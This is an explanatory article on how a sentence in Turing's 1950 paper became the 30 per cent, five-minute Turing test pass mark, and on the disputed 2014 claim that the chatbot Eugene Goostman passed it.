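# The 30 per cent, five-minute pass mark for the Turing test

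## How a sentence in Turing's 1950 paper became a pass mark

The Turing test assesses whether a machine can pass for a human in typed conversation, and the 30 per cent mark is one rule for scoring it. Judges talk to hidden players for five minutes at a time and say which are machines. A machine passes if the judges fail to identify it as a machine more than 30 per cent of the time. Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, and Huma Shah, who ran a series of contests with him, derived the figure from a 1950 paper by the British mathematician Alan Turing. The mark became famous in June 2014 as the basis for the first widely reported claim of a pass. The chatbot Eugene Goostman had scored a reported 33 per cent at a contest in London, and Warwick declared that "Alan Turing's Test was passed for the first time on Saturday". *No, the Turing Test has not been passed*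 (2014), a reply from three days later, quotes and rejects the declaration.

In one sentence, Turing's paper predicts how well computers would be playing the imitation game by about the year 2000. Later readers turned that prediction into the 30 per cent pass mark, though the paper does not explicitly set such a rule.

### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed a game to replace the question "Can machines think?" with something less vague. In its first form, the game is played by a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator of either sex, whom later writers usually call the judge. The judge sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, questions both, and must then say which is the man and which the woman. A tries to make the judge answer wrongly and may lie. In Turing's example, the man is asked about his hair and says it is shingled.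 B tries to help the judge, and probably does best by telling the truth. A and B type their answers so that the judge can't identify them by voice.

Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the part of A. Later in the paper he gave the part of B to a man, and the judge then had to tell a machine from a human being. Most people now mean this version when they speak of the Turing test. In this three-party test, the judge talks to a machine and a hidden human at the same time and knows that one of them is a machine. Under the rules Turing gave for the man and the woman, the judge has to say which player is A and which is B, and so cannot decide that both are human.

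Turing also mentioned a two-party version when answering the objection that a machine could not be conscious. He remarked that the game "with the player B omitted" resembles a viva voce, the oral examination that shows whether a student understands a subject or has merely memorised it. In a two-party test, the judge can spend the whole five minutes talking to one hidden player before saying whether it is a human or a machine. In a three-party test, the judge has to split the time between two players but can compare their replies to the same question. Percentages from the two kinds of test are therefore not directly comparable.

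### The prediction and its arithmetic

The pass mark comes from a sentence on page 442, where Turing set out his own beliefs before turning to the objections of others. He thought that "in about fifty years' time" programmers would be able to make computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ good at the imitation game. After five minutes of questions, an average interrogator's chance of making "the right identification" would be not more than 70 per cent.

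The storage figure is in binary digits, since Turing defined storage capacity as the logarithm to base two of the number of states a machine can be in. A billion binary digits is 125 megabytes. He put the capacity of the computer then working at Manchester at about 165,000, so he expected capacity to grow roughly 6,000-fold. The later pass mark omits the storage condition but keeps the others, which Turing defined loosely. He did not say what makes an interrogator average, how many interrogators are needed, or how to divide the five minutes between the two players. Earlier in the paper he had imagined testing a number of interrogators and compiling statistics on how often they made the right identification. He set that experiment aside because he was asking about imaginable computers, not existing ones.

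If the judge is right at most 70 per cent of the time, as Turing predicted, the judge is wrong at least 30 per cent of the time. That share of wrong verdicts is the machine's misidentification rate. Over a hundred games of a three-party test, a judge who tosses a coin would get about 50 right, and a perfect judge would get all 100. Turing's predicted judge gets up to 70 right, which is still clearly better than chance. If nobody could tell the machine from a person, the judge would do no better than chance.

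In a two-party test, the error rate depends on whether the judge tends to answer "human" or "machine". A judge who calls every player human misidentifies every machine, and one who calls every player a machine misidentifies none, though neither has shown any ability to tell the two apart.

Turing's sentence and the later rule also differ slightly at the boundary. "Not more than 70 per cent" includes exactly 70 per cent, so a machine misidentified exactly 30 per cent of the time fulfils Turing's sentence but fails the later rule, which requires more than 30 per cent. With thirty judges giving one verdict each, nine wrong verdicts would be enough for Turing's sentence and ten would be needed for a pass. The difference matters because the contests that used the mark were small, and one or two verdicts decided how people described them.

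### A forecast comes due

The first public contest on Turing's model took place at the Computer Museum in Boston on 8 November 1991, for an annual prize put up by Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment. Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist who served as a referee, summarised the 1950 sentence in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). He described it as a prediction that by 2000 computers would pass the test "at a reasonably sophisticated level", with the average interrogator unable to identify the computer correctly more than 70 per cent of the time. The paraphrase is fair enough, but it turns the 70 per cent into a grade of passing. It also changes "right identification" to identification of the computer, whereas Turing's judge had to identify both players.

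The Boston contest did not use 30 per cent as a threshold. The prize committee thought that no program had any chance of passing the test as Turing defined it, so it limited each conversation to one topic and forbade the judges "trickery or guile". Ten judges ranked the players from least to most human, then drew a line between those they took for computers and those they took for people. Only the ranking decided the prize. Joseph Weintraub's program, whose chosen topic was "whimsical conversation", won $1,500, and five of the ten judges took it for a person. That misidentification rate of 50 per cent is far above the later 30 per cent mark, though the conversations lasted about seven minutes instead of five. Loebner had reportedly set aside $100,000 for the first program to pass the full test at a later contest.

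Shieber did not think the 50 per cent reflected any great skill in the program. People expect non sequiturs from a whimsical talker, so the topic made the program's failures easy to excuse. Equipment trouble had also reduced the hidden humans to two, and the judges knew that there were at least two. A judge who followed the instructions but mistook one of them for a computer therefore had to mistake a computer for a human as well. Across all six programs, the judges mistook a computer for a human in eight of sixty verdicts, or 13 per cent, and five of the eight concerned Weintraub's program.

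The fifty years in Turing's prediction ended in 2000. That January, James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, brought the Loebner contest there as part of a conference on the future of the Turing test. The choice of year was deliberate, and *Loebner competition to test computers* (1999), an announcement in the student newspaper, The Dartmouth, linked the contest's significance to the prediction. Six programs and four humans took part. *College hosts computer IQ contest* (2000), in the same newspaper, reported that the judges were right 91 per cent of the time after five minutes and 93 per cent after fifteen. Turing had expected no more than 70 per cent after five minutes.

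If the 91 per cent covers all ten players, the judges mistook programs for humans less than 15 per cent of the time. The rate would have been 15 per cent if every error had concerned a program, but three of the four humans were each taken for a computer by at least one judge. Moor told the newspaper that it would be "a long, long time" before a program fooled anyone after a five-minute conversation. He later counted Turing's prediction as disconfirmed, citing this contest and the lack of any serious contender from AI research.

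One reservation about the verdict is that Moor's contest was a series of two-party tests, whereas Turing's prediction concerned the imitation game with all its players. The Loebner judges questioned their hidden players one at a time until 2003, and in pairs only from 2004, according to Shah and Warwick (2010) in *From the Buzzing in Turing's Head to Machine Intelligence Contests*. But Moor's judges scored so far above 70 per cent that it is hard to believe the format made the difference.

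### The number moves into the definition

Moor had treated the sentence as a forecast to be checked when its date came. The standard AI textbook of the period, the second edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2003), used it to define a pass. In the chapter *Philosophical Foundations*, Russell and Norvig described the Turing test as a five-minute typed conversation after which the judge guesses whether the other party is a program or a person. The program, they wrote, "passes the test if it fools the interrogator 30% of the time". They then described Turing's prediction as being that a computer would pass this test by the year 2000. They added that Turing "was wrong", because no program had come close to "the 30% criterion" against trained judges.

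The percentage in Turing's 1950 paper was part of a prediction. Russell and Norvig made it part of the test, reducing the prediction to the claim that some computer will pass. They also described a two-party test with trained judges, whereas Turing had written of an average judge. The reading Warwick relied on in 2014 was neither new nor eccentric, because students had been able to learn it from a leading textbook for eleven years.

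The Loebner Prize's silver medal required a program to convince half the judges, according to Slashdot's *ALICE Takes Medal At AI Competition* (2001). That is the chance level, and higher than the 30 per cent mark. Press coverage sometimes confused the two thresholds. ZDNet's *Bots fail to live up to Turing Test*, a report on the 2003 contest in Guildford, described the prize as based on Turing's 70 per cent prediction and said a computer would need to fool people in only one of every three attempts.

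### Near misses at Reading and Bletchley Park

The first contest Warwick and Shah built around the sentence was the 2008 Loebner final, held at Reading on 12 October. Shah (2009) listed three objectives in the post *Winner of 2008 Loebner Prize for Artificial Intelligence*. The third was to find out whether any entry could achieve what Turing's sentence describes, and Shah then quoted the sentence in full. The contest used the three-party test, with five minutes for each pair of conversations and no limits on topic. Thirteen programs took part in an online preliminary round, and five reached the final.

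Warwick and Shah (2016), in *The 2008 Reading University Turing Tests*, report 24 judges in two juries, while newspapers reported twelve. Shah and Warwick (2010), in *Hidden interlocutor misidentification in practical Turing Tests*, count 96 tests in the final. Some of these were controls that paired two humans or two machines. The organisers did not tell the judges about the controls, so that they could catch anyone who automatically answered one human and one machine every time. The figures are consistent if each of the five programs met twelve of the judges alongside a human, which makes 60 tests and leaves 36 for the controls.

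Elbot, a program by Fred Roberts, won by deceiving three of the twelve judges, or 25 per cent. A fourth would have put it over the 30 per cent mark, and much of the press reported the result as just short of a pass. The BBC's story, reposted by djtechnocrat (2008) in *Running the Turing Test in 2008*, put Elbot "5% below the pass mark". Strickland (2008), in *Computers Take the Turing Test for Artificial Intelligence, But Fall Short*, wrote that several programs had come quite close to the threshold. Only Elbot had, since Eugene Goostman, in second place, convinced one judge, or 8 per cent. In New Scientist, Robson's *Almost Human* (2008) also treated 30 per cent as the condition for passing but called the contest's rules "rather generous". Smithsonian's *Man or Computer?* kept closer to Turing's paper and described the 30 per cent as his prediction.

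The organisers turned the sentence into a standard in their own papers. *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game* (Shah and Warwick, 2010) reports that no machine achieved what its abstract calls "Turing's 30 per cent pass rate". The paper on the history of the contests describes a machine that deceives 30 per cent of a panel of judges as meeting the "Turing criteria", with a footnote to page 442 of Turing's paper, where the prediction appears.

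A result based on twelve verdicts is fragile, because a single verdict changes a program's score by eight points. According to Shah's account of the day, the judge whom Eugene convinced, a journalist from The Times, had been comparing it with a woman who was not a native speaker of English. Elbot also deceived a judge when paired with the same woman, so she was the hidden human in at least two of the four deceptions by the top two programs.

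Scott Jensen, who had screened the entries in the preliminary round, commented under Shah's post that none of the programs could fool an attentive person. He also objected that making judges follow two conversations at once rigged the test in the machines' favour. Shah replied that the paired format is harder for both the machine and the judge.

The next contest, held on 23 June 2012, produced some evidence on this point. It took place at Bletchley Park, where Turing had worked as a wartime codebreaker, on the hundredth anniversary of his birth. Thirty judges, 25 hidden humans and five programs took part in 180 five-minute tests, half of them controls. Shah, Warwick and colleagues report the other 90 in *Fundamental Artificial Intelligence*. In these, a judge conversed either with a machine alone or with a machine and a hidden human. The judges misidentified the machine in eight of the 60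 three-party tests (13 per cent) and seven of the 30 two-party tests (23 per cent).

Shah and colleagues concluded that the three-party test is almost twice as hard for a machine as the two-party test. But the seven errors they counted in the two-party tests include two cases in which the judge was unsure. Without those, the two-party rate falls to 17 per cent and most of the gap between the formats disappears, so the result only weakly supports their conclusion. Four of the eight errors in the three-party tests were verdicts of "both human", an answer that Turing's judge could not have given.

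The chatbot Eugene Goostman won first prize in a Turing test contest with a score of 29 per cent. *Chatbot Eugene put to Turing test wins first prize* (2012) describes its character as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy with a guinea pig and a gynaecologist father, and lists the consistency of this personality among the reasons it won. Popular Science's *Simulated 13-Year-Old Boy “Eugene Goostman” Wins Largest-Ever Turing Test* (2012) called the Turing test a "simple, solid bar for artificial intelligence" and reported that Eugene had nearly reached it.

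The 29 per cent must be a share of some number of verdicts other than thirty, the number of judges, because eight of thirty is 27 per cent and nine of thirty is 30. Readers of the news reports could not have known how many verdicts were counted. Shah and colleagues were by then planning another contest, at the Royal Society in London on 7 June 2014.

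## The Royal Society test of June 2014 and how it was scored

The contest took place in London on 6 and 7 June 2014, ending on the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death. Thirty judges, thirty hidden humans and five programs took part in 150 three-party tests of five minutes each. Every test paired a human with a program, without the controls the organisers had used in 2008 and 2012. *Can machines think?* (Warwick and Shah, 2015) describes six sessions with five judges in each. Each judge met each program once, with a different hidden human each time, so every program received thirty verdicts.

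The judges sat in a public room and the hidden humans in a closed one. Each judge's screen showed two message boxes, and the judge could type into either at any time, on any topic, as long as they were courteous. The organisers told the judges that each pair consisted of one human and one machine, and asked them to confirm that they understood this. They asked the hidden humans, who were unpaid, to be themselves without revealing who they were. Warwick and Shah (2016) report in *The Importance of a Human Viewpoint on Computer Natural Language Capabilities* that the judges also knew the hidden humans might include children and non-native speakers of English.

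The two papers give different accounts of what happened when time ran out. According to the 2015 paper, the judges looked over both transcripts before deciding, while the 2016 paper describes the screen cutting off and the judges relying on first impressions. Bennie Mols, a Dutch science writer who was one of the judges, recalled in Communications of the ACM that his screen went blank, which supports the 2016 account. The difference matters because a judge who can reread a conversation is more likely to notice an evaded question.

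The judges, who had answered a call for participation, included a Fellow of the Royal Society, three university professors, a member of the House of Lords and the actor Robert Llewellyn, who played a robot in the television comedy Red Dwarf. Most were very well educated, and Warwick and Shah concede that they were "not really the 'average interrogators' that Turing imagined".

### Eugene Goostman, the scores and the announcement

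As in 2012, Eugene Goostman posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa. A team led by Vladimir Veselov had begun developing the program in 2001. Veselov explained that the boy could claim to know anything, but his age made it reasonable that he did not know everything.

Eugene often deflected a question and then asked one of its own. One judge, a robotics expert, asked both players a series of short personal questions. Eugene gave its height, but when asked its weight, it replied that its grandfather had taught it not to disclose "non-solicited information", and then asked where the judge was from. When the judge later asked about its qualifications, it answered, "I'm not gonna tell you. Oooh. Anything else?" The hidden human gave brief, plain answers to much the same questions. The judge marked both players as human.

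The 2015 paper prints ten of Eugene's conversations. In all ten, Eugene asked about the judge's work or home, and in four it used the same sentence, "And I forgot to ask you where you are from". No judge could notice the repetition, because each met the program only once. Warwick and Shah attribute Eugene's success to its character, its stock questions and its occasional spelling errors. They add that it often did worse when the judge kept control of the conversation. But the ten printed conversations are the ones that counted in Eugene's favour. Without the other twenty, readers cannot check whether the same tricks failed as often as they worked.

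Eugene scored 33 per cent (10 of 30 verdicts), Elbot 27 per cent (8), JFred 20 per cent (6), Ultra Hal 13 per cent (4) and Cleverbot 7 per cent (2). Across all 150 tests, the judges failed to identify the machine 30 times, or in 20 per cent of tests.

The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced on 8 June that Eugene had "managed to convince 33% of the human judges" that it was human. Warwick expected some people to object that other programs had passed before. He based the claim that Eugene was the first on the number of simultaneous tests, the independent verification and the free choice of topic. John Barnden, a professor at the University of Birmingham, led the verification of the scores.

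The pass rule had been public since 2 June, when the University of Reading's *Computer or human* (2014) said that a computer passes if it is "mistaken for a human more than 30% of the time". The organisers gave conflicting accounts of the event's purpose. Newscana's *No SkyNet* (2014), a repost of a New Scientist article, quotes Shah's email inviting the writer to take part. Shah wrote that the aim was not to find out whether a machine could reach 30 per cent, since one had already scored 50 per cent in 1991. The 2016 paper, however, describes the experiment as an attempt to find out whether a machine could exceed 30 per cent.

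### The "unsure" verdicts

The ten transcripts behind the 33 per cent figure appeared a year after the announcement. Judges could mark each player as human, machine or unsure, and Warwick and Shah counted every verdict on Eugene other than "machine" as a misidentification. Of the ten judges they counted, six called Eugene human (transcripts 1, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 10) and four were unsure (transcripts 3, 5, 6 and 8). Eugene had therefore convinced 20 per cent of the judges that it was human, rather than 33 per cent, and did not pass under the rule as the university had worded it on 2 June.

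The organisers' descriptions of the result changed over time. On the contest's blog, Turing Tests in 2014, Shah wrote that a third of the judges had scored Eugene "as a human", which the transcripts contradict. Coventry University's *Turing test transcripts reveal how chatbot 'Eugene' duped the judges* (2015) more accurately reports that ten judges could not identify the chatbot as a machine. In Cambridge Blog's *Turing's Imitation Game* (2016), Shah was asked whether a machine had passed the test. She said no, "not in the sense that Turing would have envisaged", and described the 2014 result as a first challenge overcome.

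Warwick and Shah (2015), in *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity*, give the machine a point when a judge is unsure. They base this on Turing's phrase "the right identification", arguing that anything other than a right identification is a wrong one. An unsure judge has not identified the machine, but Turing's judge had to say which player was which. An unsure judge who must answer will guess, and will be right about half the time. Counting every "unsure" as an error therefore overstates how often the judges would have been wrong if forced to choose.

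The organisers call their count strict because it ignores judges' mistakes about the hidden human. On another reading, which they credit to the philosopher Saul Traiger, a judge must identify both players correctly. Three more judges fail by this standard, because judges 9 and 14 called both players machines and judge 11 recognised Eugene but was unsure about the human. That brings the total to 13 in 30, or 43 per cent. Warwick and Shah prefer the lower figure because the higher one counts the hidden human's failings in the machine's favour.

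Their rule can also credit a machine that isn't working. Warwick and Shah (2016), in *Taking the Fifth Amendment in Turing's Imitation Game*, describe a 2014 test in which a technical fault kept Cleverbot silent for all five minutes. The judge typed six messages, got no reply and gave a verdict of "unsure", which counted as a misidentification. No judge in the contest called Cleverbot human, so its 7 per cent consists of two "unsure" verdicts, at least one of them from a silent test.

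In the 2008 contest, four of the twelve judges of Brother Jerome, a program that suffered similar faults, answered "unsure". That is 33 per cent, the same rate as Eugene's in 2014, yet the organisers reported that no machine reached 30 per cent in 2008. Warwick and Shah write that it would be "churlish" to suggest that Brother Jerome passed, but that a rigorous reading of the test leads to that conclusion. They call the possibility of passing by silence a "serious flaw in the Turing test".

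The flaw seems to be in the score sheet rather than in Turing's game. The judge who faced the silent Cleverbot correctly recognised the other player as human, and would almost certainly have been right if required to say which of the two was the machine.

### The same verdicts as a forced choice

Warwick and Shah did not estimate how Eugene would have scored if the judges had been forced to choose which player was the human, so the estimate below is calculated from their published verdicts. It assumes that each judge would have picked the player they had rated more human, with "human" ranking above "unsure" and "unsure" above "machine". Equal ratings count as a tie.

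| Verdict on Eugene | Verdict on the hidden human | Judges | Counted in the 33 per cent | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Machine | 2 (transcripts 1, 10) | Yes | Wrong |
| Unsure | Machine | 1 (transcript 8) | Yes | Wrong |
| Human | Human | 4 (transcripts 2, 4, 7, 9) | Yes | Tie |
| Unsure | Unsure | 1 (transcript 3) | Yes | Tie |
| Machine | Machine | 2 (judges 9, 14) | No | Tie |
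| Unsure | Human | 2 (transcripts 5, 6) | Yes | Right |
| Machine | Unsure | 1 (judge 11) | No | Right |
| Machine | Human | 17 | No | Right |

Three verdicts lean towards the wrong answer, twenty lean towards the right one and seven are ties. Splitting the ties evenly gives 6.5 wrong answers out of 30, or about 22 per cent. The figure would be 10 per cent if every tied judge had chosen correctly and 33 per cent if every one had chosen wrongly. Eugene would have exceeded the 30 per cent mark only if all seven had chosen wrongly, a 1 in 128 chance if they had tossed coins.

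The estimate is rough, because a judge who marked both players human may still have had a preference between them, and judges who knew they had to choose might have asked different questions. But only two of the thirty judges, those in transcripts 1 and 10, took the machine for the human and the human for the machine, which is the only wrong answer Turing's rules allow.

### How little ten verdicts in thirty prove

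By the organisers' own count, if any one of the four unsure judges had written "machine", Eugene would have scored exactly 30 per cent and failed, since a pass required more than 30. But two of the organisers' later papers put the threshold at "30% or more", which that score would have met.

Thirty verdicts also give only an imprecise estimate of how often judges would misidentify a program in the long run. For ten out of thirty, the 95 per cent confidence interval, a standard range of long-run rates compatible with the result, is about 19 to 51 per cent. A program with a true rate of 30 per cent would score ten or more about 41 per cent of the time, and one with a true rate of 20 per cent about 6 per cent of the time. The result is therefore fair evidence that Eugene's rate, counted this way, was above 20 per cent, but very weak evidence that it was above 30.

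Even the 6 per cent makes the result look more impressive than it was, because it is the chance for a single program, and any of the five competing could have produced the headline. If all five had a true rate of 20 per cent, the average across the contest, and the tests were independent, at least one program would fool ten or more judges in about 27 per cent of such contests.

Warwick and Shah also see a steady improvement in the best machine's score since 2008, from 25 to 29 to 33 per cent, but differences that small could easily be due to chance.

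The rate also depends on who the judges are. Warwick and Shah think it unlikely that a machine of the time could have fooled 30 per cent of a jury of twelve computer scientists or other experts.

### The child persona and the shared five minutes

Critics objected to the conduct of the test as well as to its pass mark. One complaint was that Eugene's persona excused its mistakes. Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* reports that Murray Shanahan, a professor in the college's computing department, objected that the designers had bent the rules by choosing a character with a limited ability to communicate. Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist, disputed Warwick's description of the conversations as unrestricted, arguing that a child who is not a native speaker of English is in effect a restriction.

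Shieber (2014), in *…that's not Turing's Test…*, recalls an old parody of this approach by John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". To mock a program that imitated a paranoid patient, McCarthy proposed an electric typewriter as a model of an autistic child, since it would hum and never answer, and experts could not tell its transcripts from real ones. His example shows that, with the right persona, any failure to respond counts as part of the imitation.

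Warwick and Shah reply that a machine needs some character to pass for a person, and that Eugene does not reveal the basis of its character in most of the ten transcripts. The transcripts support this second point, since Eugene gives its age as 13 in only one of them and mentions Ukraine in two.

But the reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Four of the six judges who called Eugene human thought it was a non-native speaker, and it had told only one of those four where it came from. The other three presumably inferred this from its English. The organisers had warned the judges to expect non-native speakers, so the judges had a reason to excuse faulty grammar and missed points before Eugene gave them one. Its supposed age seems to have mattered less, as only two of the six took it for a teenager.

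Another complaint concerned time. Luke Hunsberger, a computer scientist at Vassar College who was one of the judges, told Shieber that the five minutes covered both conversations and that the system was often slow to respond. He estimated that this left time for about four or five exchanges with each player. Mols (2014), in *Chattbot Eugene passes Turing Test*, also describes each five-minute session as a simultaneous chat with two players, though he believed he had still spotted four of the five programs. The ten transcripts that the organisers published fit Hunsberger's estimate. In them, the judges sent Eugene four to nine messages, about six on average, and sent the hidden human three to six.

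The organisers accept that each player got about two and a half minutes on average. In their reply to critics, they note that Turing's sentence could mean five minutes for both players together or five minutes for each. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher who had worked with Turing during the war, read it the first way. The organisers call the second reading "the Sloman view". Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher, was himself a judge in 2014. The organisers also say that the three-party test is harder for machines despite the shorter time, though their 2012 results support this only weakly.

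They also defend the five-minute limit by saying that conversational programs were not ready for anything longer, and that it would be extremely difficult for a machine to fool a judge for twenty minutes. In doing so, they concede the critics' point that Eugene's score depended on the conversations being short.

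## Whether Turing stated a criterion or made a forecast

While some critics objected to the child persona and the short conversations, others in June 2014 denied that Turing had ever set a 30 per cent pass mark. Jack Copeland, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand and an editor of Turing's writings, argued in HuffPost's *Why Eugene Goostman Did Not Pass the Turing Test* that Shah and Warwick had mistaken a prediction about the year 2000 for a criterion for passing.

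In their fullest defence of the mark, the organisers, Warwick and Shah, concede that Turing never wrote out rules for his test and that the sentence reads more like a prediction. They still contend that it amounts to a rule.

### The case for a criterion

The main argument for reading Turing's sentence as a criterion is that it is the only place where he attached figures to the game. Anyone who wants to run the game needs a length for the conversations and a score to aim at, and the 1950 paper gives no figures other than five minutes and 70 per cent. But this shows only that an experimenter who wants numbers from Turing has to use these, and he may still have left the standard open.

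Warwick and Shah also use Turing's sentence selectively. They treat the percentage and the five minutes as rules but ignore the storage capacity, which they replace with an ellipsis when quoting the sentence in their report on the 2014 contest. Nobody would disqualify a program for needing more than 125 megabytes. If the date and the storage capacity are part of a forecast, the percentage and the five minutes seem to be part of it too.

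Turing expected somebody to count verdicts and compare the result with his figure. He set aside the idea of compiling statistics on existing computers but promised to return to the question, and in section 7 he wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from "waiting for the end of the century and then doing the experiment described". That view is the one he stated at the beginning of section 6, where the 70 per cent appears. This is evidence against *The Turing Test Is Not A Gallup Poll*, a blog post that dismisses the sentence containing that figure as a throwaway remark. It does not make the figure a pass mark, though, because a forecast also needs a threshold if anyone is to check it. A count above 30 per cent in 2000 would have shown that Turing was right about the progress of computing, whether or not it also meant that a machine had passed his test.

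Another passage in section 7 comes closer to linking the 70 per cent with success. At the end of section 5, Turing asked whether a computer could be made to play the game "satisfactorily", and the sentence that begins "I believe" is part of his answer. In section 7 he wrote that he would be surprised if "satisfactory playing" needed more than 10⁹ binary digits of storage, the same capacity as in the prediction. He then reckoned that about sixty programmers, each producing a thousand digits a day, might finish the job in fifty years, the same period as in the prediction. (Sixty thousand digits a day for fifty years comes to about 1.1 billion.) Turing probably had one machine in mind, and if so he thought a computer that judges identify no more than 70 per cent of the time would be playing satisfactorily.

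The inference is reasonable but has gaps. Turing added that the schedule would hold only if nothing went into the waste-paper basket, so he may have expected the programmers to fall short by 2000. Even if he would have been satisfied with a machine that interrogators identified correctly 70 per cent of the time, he did not say that a machine they identified 75 per cent of the time would have failed.

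### The case for a forecast

Turing introduced the passage by saying that he would explain his own beliefs, and he ended it by defending conjectures, which he thought harmless as long as writers keep them apart from proved facts. Directly after the 70 per cent figure he stated another belief, which nobody takes for a rule, that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. At least one early reader, the BBC executive Christopher Holme, read the whole paper this way. While considering Turing for a radio talk, he wrote in a letter that Turing "does no more than declare his faith" in what would soon be practicable. Diane Proudfoot, a colleague of Copeland's, quotes the letter in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

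Kevin Korb, an AI researcher who has taught at Monash University in Australia, goes further and attributes Turing's modest figures to caution. He contrasts them with the confidence of Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who predicted in 1957 that success would come within ten years, and calls using them as defining conditions an "absurd abuse" of Turing's caution. Korb's objection to treating the figures as defining conditions is well founded, but the motive he gives is a guess. Turing gave no reason for choosing 70 per cent over 60 or 80, and in the surrounding lines he argued for stating bold conjectures openly.

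Shieber holds that a machine passes only when judges do no better than chance. Because 70 per cent is well above chance, he reads Turing as predicting success at something much easier than the test. This makes good sense of the sentence, since it explains how Turing could forecast 70 per cent without being satisfied with it. But Turing's paper does not set chance as the standard either. Shieber infers that standard from the idea that the machine should be indistinguishable from a person, which is a natural interpretation of the game.

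Critics also pointed out that Eugene was not the first machine to pass under the organisers' rule. Shieber suggests that Eliza, a 1960s program that turned users' statements into questions, had arguably fulfilled the prediction about thirty-five years early. Imperial College London cites PARRY, which imitated a patient with schizophrenia and reportedly fooled 48 per cent of psychiatrists in 1972.

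Neither example is close to Turing's game. Korb's example of Eliza's success is the secretary of Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the program. She thought she was exchanging messages with Weizenbaum himself, so she was not trying to detect a machine. Copeland mentions a later series of ten interviews with PARRY and human patients that produced five errors, but in only one was the program mistaken for a person. Even a better example would show only that the mark is low, and Turing could still have set it.

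### The "as often" standard

The 1950 paper also contains an alternative to the 30 per cent mark. In its first section, Turing asked whether the judge would "decide wrongly as often" when a machine takes the man's place as when the game is played between a man and a woman. This was one of the questions he put in place of "Can machines think?". In his introduction to the paper, Copeland treats the game between a man and a woman as part of the scoring, not just a way of introducing the test. On this reading, experimenters have to run both games, and the machine must fool judges at least as often as the men do.

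The pass mark can't be set until somebody has played the game with men and women, as researchers later did when testing language models. A machine that fooled judges 33 per cent of the time would pass if the men had fooled them 20 per cent of the time, but fail if the men had managed 45 per cent. Thirty per cent would be the right mark only by coincidence, and Shieber's chance level would be right only if the men were as convincing as the women. The mark would also vary with the men's skill and with what judges believe about the sexes, neither of which has much to do with computers.

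Comparing two samples is less precise than comparing one sample with a fixed mark. With thirty verdicts in each game and a true error rate of 30 per cent in both, the two results could easily differ by 20 percentage points by chance. A contest the size of the 2014 one could not have settled the matter by this standard.

Turing's wording supports Copeland's reading, because Turing said that his new questions replace the old one but did not say this about the 70 per cent figure. However, he did not repeat the comparison when he restated his question later in the paper. In section 3 he asked whether imaginable computers would "do well", and in section 5 whether one could play "satisfactorily" with a man as B. He may have taken the comparison for granted or lost interest in it.

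The entry on the Turing test in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports the 30 per cent mark and the comparison with the man-woman game as competing ways of scoring, without choosing between them. It adds a third, on which a machine passes if it does better than chance at convincing the judge that it is the human. Taken literally, this third standard is too strict, because it would fail a machine that nobody could tell from a person. Such a machine would win half its games in the long run, which is no better than chance.

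The same entry says that Turing set neither a duration nor a number of games, and that he did not even require a time limit. Warwick and Shah say that he set five minutes, "no more and no less". This disagreement depends on how the same sentence is read, because both the 70 per cent and the five minutes come from it. If the 70 per cent is only part of a forecast, so are the five minutes, and an hour-long test is just as faithful to Turing.

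### The 1952 broadcast

Turing returned to the subject in *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (1952), a BBC radio discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. Both sides in the dispute over Eugene quote the discussion.

Warwick and Shah value Turing's 1952 radio discussion because in it he spoke of a machine passing, a word that his 1950 prediction lacks. He said that the machine must pretend to be a man and will pass only if the pretence is "reasonably convincing". It must fool a "considerable proportion of a jury", whose members should not be experts on machines. Warwick and Shah infer from the word "jury" that twelve judges are enough.

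A "considerable proportion" need not be half, so the phrase weakens the case for requiring 50 per cent. It is consistent with a mark of 30 per cent, but equally with 20 or 40. The jurors must also be "taken in", which hardly describes the four judges who were unsure about Eugene.

The 1952 version is also a different test. The jury questions one hidden player at a time, and Turing wanted that player sometimes to be a man so that jurors could not just answer "machine" every time. His worry was justified. Copeland's introduction to the transcript notes that judges at Dartmouth in January 2000 took humans for computers ten times and never took a computer for a human. If judges lean towards "machine", they will accept even a perfect imitation less than half the time, because they can't tell it from the real people they also reject. Fifty per cent therefore has no special standing in a two-party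 test, and Turing's vague phrase may allow for this. It is not evidence for either 30 or 50 per cent in the three-party game of 1950.

Critics favour a passage a little later in the broadcast, in which Newman remarked that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, and Turing replied, "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say." In IEEE Spectrum, Proudfoot concludes that it is a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass around the beginning of this century. If 30 per cent was the pass mark, Turing expected a pass by about 2000 when he wrote the paper, but little more than a year later, on the radio, he expected none before 2052. If the figure was a forecast of partial success, he could consistently have held both views. Copeland thinks the 1952 prediction concerns a more substantial kind of success, and he restates it in terms of the "as often" standard,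 which neither Turing nor Newman mentioned in the exchange.

The two predictions are harder to reconcile than this suggests. Newman asked when a machine would "stand any chance", and a machine that fools 30 per cent of judges surely stands some. Taken literally, Turing's reply contradicts his earlier forecast on either reading of the 70 per cent. He may have become more pessimistic, or he may have been thinking of a harder contest. Nobody had mentioned a time limit, and Newman had just offered to make up some of the questions. Newman knew the Manchester computer well and was the kind of expert Turing wanted to keep off the jury.

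Proudfoot reports that the speakers read from a prepared script, to which Turing had made more changes than anyone else, so the reply should not be dismissed as a slip of the tongue. It counts somewhat against a pass mark due in 2000, but it concerns a different and perhaps harder test, so it cannot show what Turing meant by a figure he had published earlier.

### What a pass is supposed to prove

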